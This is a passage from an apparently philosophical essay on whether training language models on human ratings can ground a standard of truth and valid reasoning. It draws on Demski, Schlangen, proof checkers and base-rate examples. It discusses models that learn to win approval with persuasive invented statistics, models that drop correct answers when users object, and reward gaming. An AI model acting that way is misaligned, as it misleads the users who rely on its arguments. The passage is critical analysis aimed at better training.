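Suppose that when someone asks whether it rained, a is 0.45 and d is 0.15, with the remaining probability on answers such as "I can't say". The model's credence in rain is then 0.75. When someone asks whether it did *not* rain, a and d are both 0.3, so its credence in no rain is 0.5. The two credences add up to 1.25, and by the accuracy argument, lowering both by 0.125 would bring the pair closer to the truth whether or not it rained. This is a fault in a model fine-tuned for truthfulness, but in a pre-trained model it may accurately reflect what people write.

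Developers train most of the models that people use on incoherent text and then fine-tune them. Hofweber and colleagues say that when such a model contradicts itself, it is hard to tell whether it has failed to be truthful or succeeded in imitating its training text. They suggest studying models trained on text with controlled incoherence.

They also mention the problem that a rater can reward only what she believes to be true. The problem is worse on Millikan's account of functions, because training on ratings preserves whatever in the model led to approved answers, even when the raters were wrong and the answers were false. It is therefore doubtful that ratings alone can give a model's states the function of being true rather than winning approval.

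Schlangen (2022), in *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, thinks that using language takes more than getting things right. He distinguishes conforming to a norm from participating in it. A program that captions pictures of tigers "tiger" conforms to a norm. A person who says "There is a tiger" also commits herself to the claim that a mammal is there, and to having a good reason for saying so. If a friend thinks the animal is a leopard, he can object that leopards have spots and tigers have stripes. Schlangen cites a study of several languages to show how common such corrections are: people tried to repair a misunderstanding about once every 1.4 minutes. People can also dispute the norms themselves, as in the 1893 case in which the US Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes were vegetables for tax purposes.

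Models can now give reasons and respond to objections much better than they could when Schlangen wrote. But a model that gives up a correct answer as soon as the user objects is not answering for its claim. A model also cannot suffer the consequences of being wrong, so Schlangen says the organisations that deploy it must take responsibility for its commitments.

Participating in a norm doesn't make it good, as the villagers show, but participation helps expose mistakes, because someone can reply that the bucket is empty. Schlangen also doubts that training data contain one set of correct norms for a model to learn. This doubt is plausible for a category like "weed", which depends on what the gardener wants, but less so for whether an argument has a counterexample.

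### Learning from raters who make mistakes

Developers could design the training to allow for raters' mistakes. In *Learning Normativity*, Abram Demski says that approval "should not be treated as a gold standard" and takes children learning a language as his model. A child can't treat everything she hears as correct, because the people around her, including her teachers, make mistakes. Nobody can state all the rules of English either. She still learns it, and may end up speaking it better than her teachers. What people do, what they approve of and the rules they state all carry information about correct usage, but none of them defines it.

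A system built on this idea would treat ratings as uncertain evidence. Suppose half of a model's arguments are correct, and raters approve 90 per cent of the correct ones and 41 per cent of the incorrect ones. The probability that an approved argument is correct is then 0.90/(0.90 + 0.41), or about 69 per cent. If the model becomes more persuasive and raters approve 65 per cent of the incorrect arguments, the probability falls to 58 per cent. Ordinary training would still reward approval as much as before, while a system of Demski's kind should learn to give approval less weight.

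The system should also be able to reinterpret a rating. For example, a rater might approve an argument because she thinks a quotation in it is fair, when the model took it out of context. If the system worked out her reason, it could learn that she wants fair quotations and mark down the argument she approved.

To interpret ratings, though, the system needs feedback on its interpretations, and that feedback is also fallible, so the system has to learn how to interpret it too, and so on. Demski wants a system that learns at all these levels at once and applies what it learns at one level to the others. His follow-up, *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, presents this partly as a way to recover from human error, since a mistake that designers build in at any level would otherwise be permanent. It also calls for people to be able to give feedback on the system's ways of thinking as well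 as its results, and to correct every part of the process, including the part that handles their corrections.

This is still a research programme, not a method. Jérémy, who reviewed it with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, notes that Demski's first design does not meet Demski's own requirements. Jérémy adds that a system that judges itself would depend heavily on its starting point, and that two such systems might reach different conclusions. He also objects to the comparison with language, because journalists and novelists follow different norms and so language has no single correct usage.

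The objection about language matters less for reasoning, because a journalist and a novelist can agree that an argument has a counterexample. The worry about starting points is more serious. If raters at every level shared the villagers' belief about wet roads, and the system had no information about an empty bucket or a dewy morning, it would have no evidence that the raters were wrong. More levels of feedback help only if some of the feedback depends on the facts.

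### The argument from reliance

The case for going beyond ratings has three premises:

1. Ratings and validity sometimes diverge.
2. Where they diverge, training on ratings follows the ratings.
3. The people who use a model rely on its arguments being valid.

It concludes that ratings alone are not enough. "Validity" here must include the support that a good inductive argument gives its conclusion, since few arguments outside mathematics are strictly valid.

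Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved many wrong answers, which is good evidence for the first premise. Someone who holds the approval account can accept that premise too, just as Brandom accepts that a guard might beat a woman who showed the right leaf. Only someone who thinks the ratings themselves determine what is correct has to reject it. They would have to say that the models got better at reasoning when their invented statistics convinced more evaluators.

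One reply is that better-informed raters would close the gap between approval and truth. Adding more raters of the same kind would not close it, because if each rater independently has a 65 per cent chance of approving a certain wrong answer, a majority of 11 will approve it about 85 per cent of the time. Experts with plenty of time would do much better, and Coyne recommends choosing raters for their expertise when the question is factual. But a developer has to know who tends to be right to identify the experts, so choosing them already requires a standard other than the ratings. Experts also miss errors, as mathematicians did when they accepted Kempe's proof for eleven years.

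A defender of ratings could appeal instead to ideal raters, who never overlook anything and whose approval would match validity exactly. But developers have no access to such raters, who count as ideal because they never approve an argument that has a counterexample. Their approval would reliably show which arguments are valid, but it would not be what makes those arguments valid.

The second premise is true as a tendency. Training makes approved answers more likely, but this doesn't mean the model wants approval. Training rewards answers that raters approve by mistake just as it rewards those they approve correctly. But if raters judge simple arguments correctly and never see difficult ones, the model may still learn to reason soundly about both. On most of the questions that Shapira and colleagues tried, selecting for high reward made a model more truthful. Problems arise when raters keep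 making the same kind of mistake and training strongly favours what they prefer. In *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that a reward can represent a norm only as a penalty for breaking it, which a large enough gain can outweigh.

Demski's system would be an exception to the second premise, since it wouldn't always follow the ratings. But it could depart from them only by treating them as evidence of something else, so it still illustrates the conclusion.

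As for the third premise, people don't always want valid arguments. A best man wants a funny speech, and a student preparing for a debate may want the most persuasive case for her side. But someone who asks whether two medicines are safe to take together relies on the reasoning, even if he hopes the answer is yes. People who never use the model may also rely on its answers. If the baker asks a model about last night's weather and tells Marta the answer, she needs it to be true, even though nobody asked her to rate it.

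Users need good arguments as well as true conclusions. A user who can't check a conclusion has to judge it by the argument, and she may use the same argument again on other problems. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the sixes gets the right answer, 1/4, but the same method gives the wrong answer for most other fractions.

The three premises show that developers need a standard beyond the ratings they collect, but not that this standard is truth. A follower of Goodman could say that the standard is the settled practice of the wider community. The reason for the third premise counts against this reply. Suppose all the engineers in a country accept an argument that a bridge is safe, and their settled methods support it, but the argument has a flaw that none of them has noticed. Drivers rely on the argument as much as they would if it were sound, but the engineers' agreement doesn't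 make the bridge safe. The drivers need the conclusion to be true, and the argument to be of a kind that leads to true conclusions.

### Who chooses the checker

Another objection is that people choose every checker. They write the answer keys, pick the axioms, program Lean and decide which tests software must pass. A checkable reward would then be an indirect form of human approval, and talk of truth would add nothing.

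People choose the checkers, but that doesn't let them decide the result of each check. A mathematician who accepts Lean's rules may be dismayed to find that his own proof doesn't pass. With ratings, people approve or disapprove of each answer, so an argument can score highly just by pleasing them.

The objection also makes it hard to explain why people replace their checkers. The town will get new scales if the old ones give three different weights for the same sack. A developer who finds that faulty programs pass two easy tests will add harder ones. Both act because they have discovered that their checker lets errors through, not simply because they have changed their minds about what to approve of. A checker can let errors through only if something else determines what an error is.

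The objection is right that people still have to decide what is worth checking. If they choose badly, training will reward the model for the wrong thing even if the checker works perfectly.

### A standard, a signal and a list of rules

Someone who says that models need a standard of truth could be asking for any of three things. The first is a standard that makes an inference correct or incorrect whether or not anybody can tell. The second is a training signal that tracks this standard, so that correct inferences tend to earn more reward. The third is a list of explicit rules about which inferences are allowed.

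The argument from reliance supports having a standard and using a signal that tracks it wherever such a signal is available. It doesn't show that anyone must write down the rules of good reasoning, because a standard can exist without them. For example, a forecast of rain is right if it rains. A developer can score forecasts by their squared error once the weather is known, and a model can learn to forecast well from those scores even if nobody can state the rules it uses. R1-Zero improved at mathematics in much the same way, using scores from a program that mostly compared its final answers with the correct ones.

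Arithmetic is a stricter example of a standard that no list of explicit rules can fully capture. On the usual view, every statement about whole numbers is either true or false, so the standard covers every case. But Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any system of axioms and rules that a program can check, and that proves only truths, leaves some truths of arithmetic unproved.

Explicit rules don't guarantee a good standard either. The two rules for "tonk" are clear, but together they allow any statement to be derived from any other. There may also be a standard but no usable training signal. For example, a historian's explanation of a war can be mistaken even if no program or panel could ever show that it is.

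Where a signal exists, it may be too slow or expensive to use for every answer. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes arrangements in which a slow test against reality constrains a faster guide that may be wrong. Bankruptcy constrains companies in this way, but it is too slow and destructive for managers to use to judge each decision. Developers could train models with ratings as the fast guide and correct the ratings against slower tests of whether the answers were true, so that the ratings would not define what counts as a mistake.

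### A proof, a diagnosis and a moral argument

How far developers can meet these needs depends on the kind of reasoning:

| | What makes an inference an error | Available signal | Explicit rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | A case in which the premises are true and the conclusion false | A proof checker | Complete for a chosen formal system |
| Diagnosis | More or less confidence than the evidence supports | Later test results, often delayed or missing | Partial, such as the laws of probability |
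| Moral argument | An invalid step or a false factual premise; people dispute what else | Checks on the steps and the facts | Partial, such as the rules of logic |

For a proof, a developer can have all three. Ratings are still useful for qualities that a checker doesn't measure, such as clarity. Coyne recommends training for each quality separately and using raters in whatever role suits it. Under this approach, the checker would score a proof's steps and readers would score its explanation, so that a charming style could not make up for a gap in the proof.

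The signal is weaker in medicine. Suppose 1 patient in 100 has a disease, and a test is positive for 90 per cent of those who have it and 9 per cent of those who don't. A model reasons that because the test catches 90 per cent of cases, a patient who tests positive probably has the disease. Many raters would find this convincing. But among 1,000 patients, 9 of the 10 with the disease will test positive, and so will about 89 of the 990 without it. So only 9 of the 98 patients who test positive, or about 9 per cent, have the disease. The model overlooked how many positive tests come from patients without the disease, much as the villagers forgot how often the road is wet for other reasons.

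The standard here is how likely the disease is, given the evidence. A developer who later learned the true diagnoses could score the model's credences against them. Over the 98 positive tests, a credence of 0.9 has an average squared error of about 0.74, while a credence of 0.09 has an error of about 0.08. Training on these scores would favour the better inference even without explicit instruction about base rates. But the scores could be misleading if doctors followed up only the patients who already seemed ill, because the disease would then look more common than it is. Explicit rules help with the arithmetic, but they don't determine which past patients are similar enough to this one to count. Experts' ratings can provide evidence about that.

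Moral arguments are harder because people disagree about what would make their premises correct. The philosopher Peter Geach discussed this example: if tormenting the cat is bad, then so is getting your little brother to do it; tormenting the cat is bad; so getting your little brother to do it is bad. The argument is a modus ponens, and hardly anyone would deny that it is valid. Geach used it to challenge philosophers who think that calling something bad isn't a claim that could be true, since they have to explain what a valid moral argument preserves, if not truth. Whatever their explanation, a developer can train a model to notice when a moral argument changes the meaning of a word halfway through or relies on a false claim about what cats can feel.

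For moral premises, the role of ratings depends on whether there are moral truths. If there are, ratings are evidence of them, though people disagree about how good that evidence is. If there are none, Coyne would let designers use their own judgement or give a representative group the authority to decide. Coyne also favours giving such a group authority over how a model handles some factual questions, such as whether it should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to discuss it. The group could reasonably decide whether the model should answer, but its decision would not change who won.

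*Can AI learn human societal norms from social feedback*, a forum post whose author claims no expertise, raises the concern that training on a community's feedback would teach models to treat popular beliefs as true. It suggests rewarding habits of reasoning instead, such as saying when a claim is controversial and stating opposing views fairly. Suppose a user believes that eating meat is wrong, though 90 per cent of people think it is fine. The model could tell her that most people reject her premise and then help her work out what follows from it. Raters could judge how fairly the model described the disagreement, but what follows from her premise does not depend on how many people share it.
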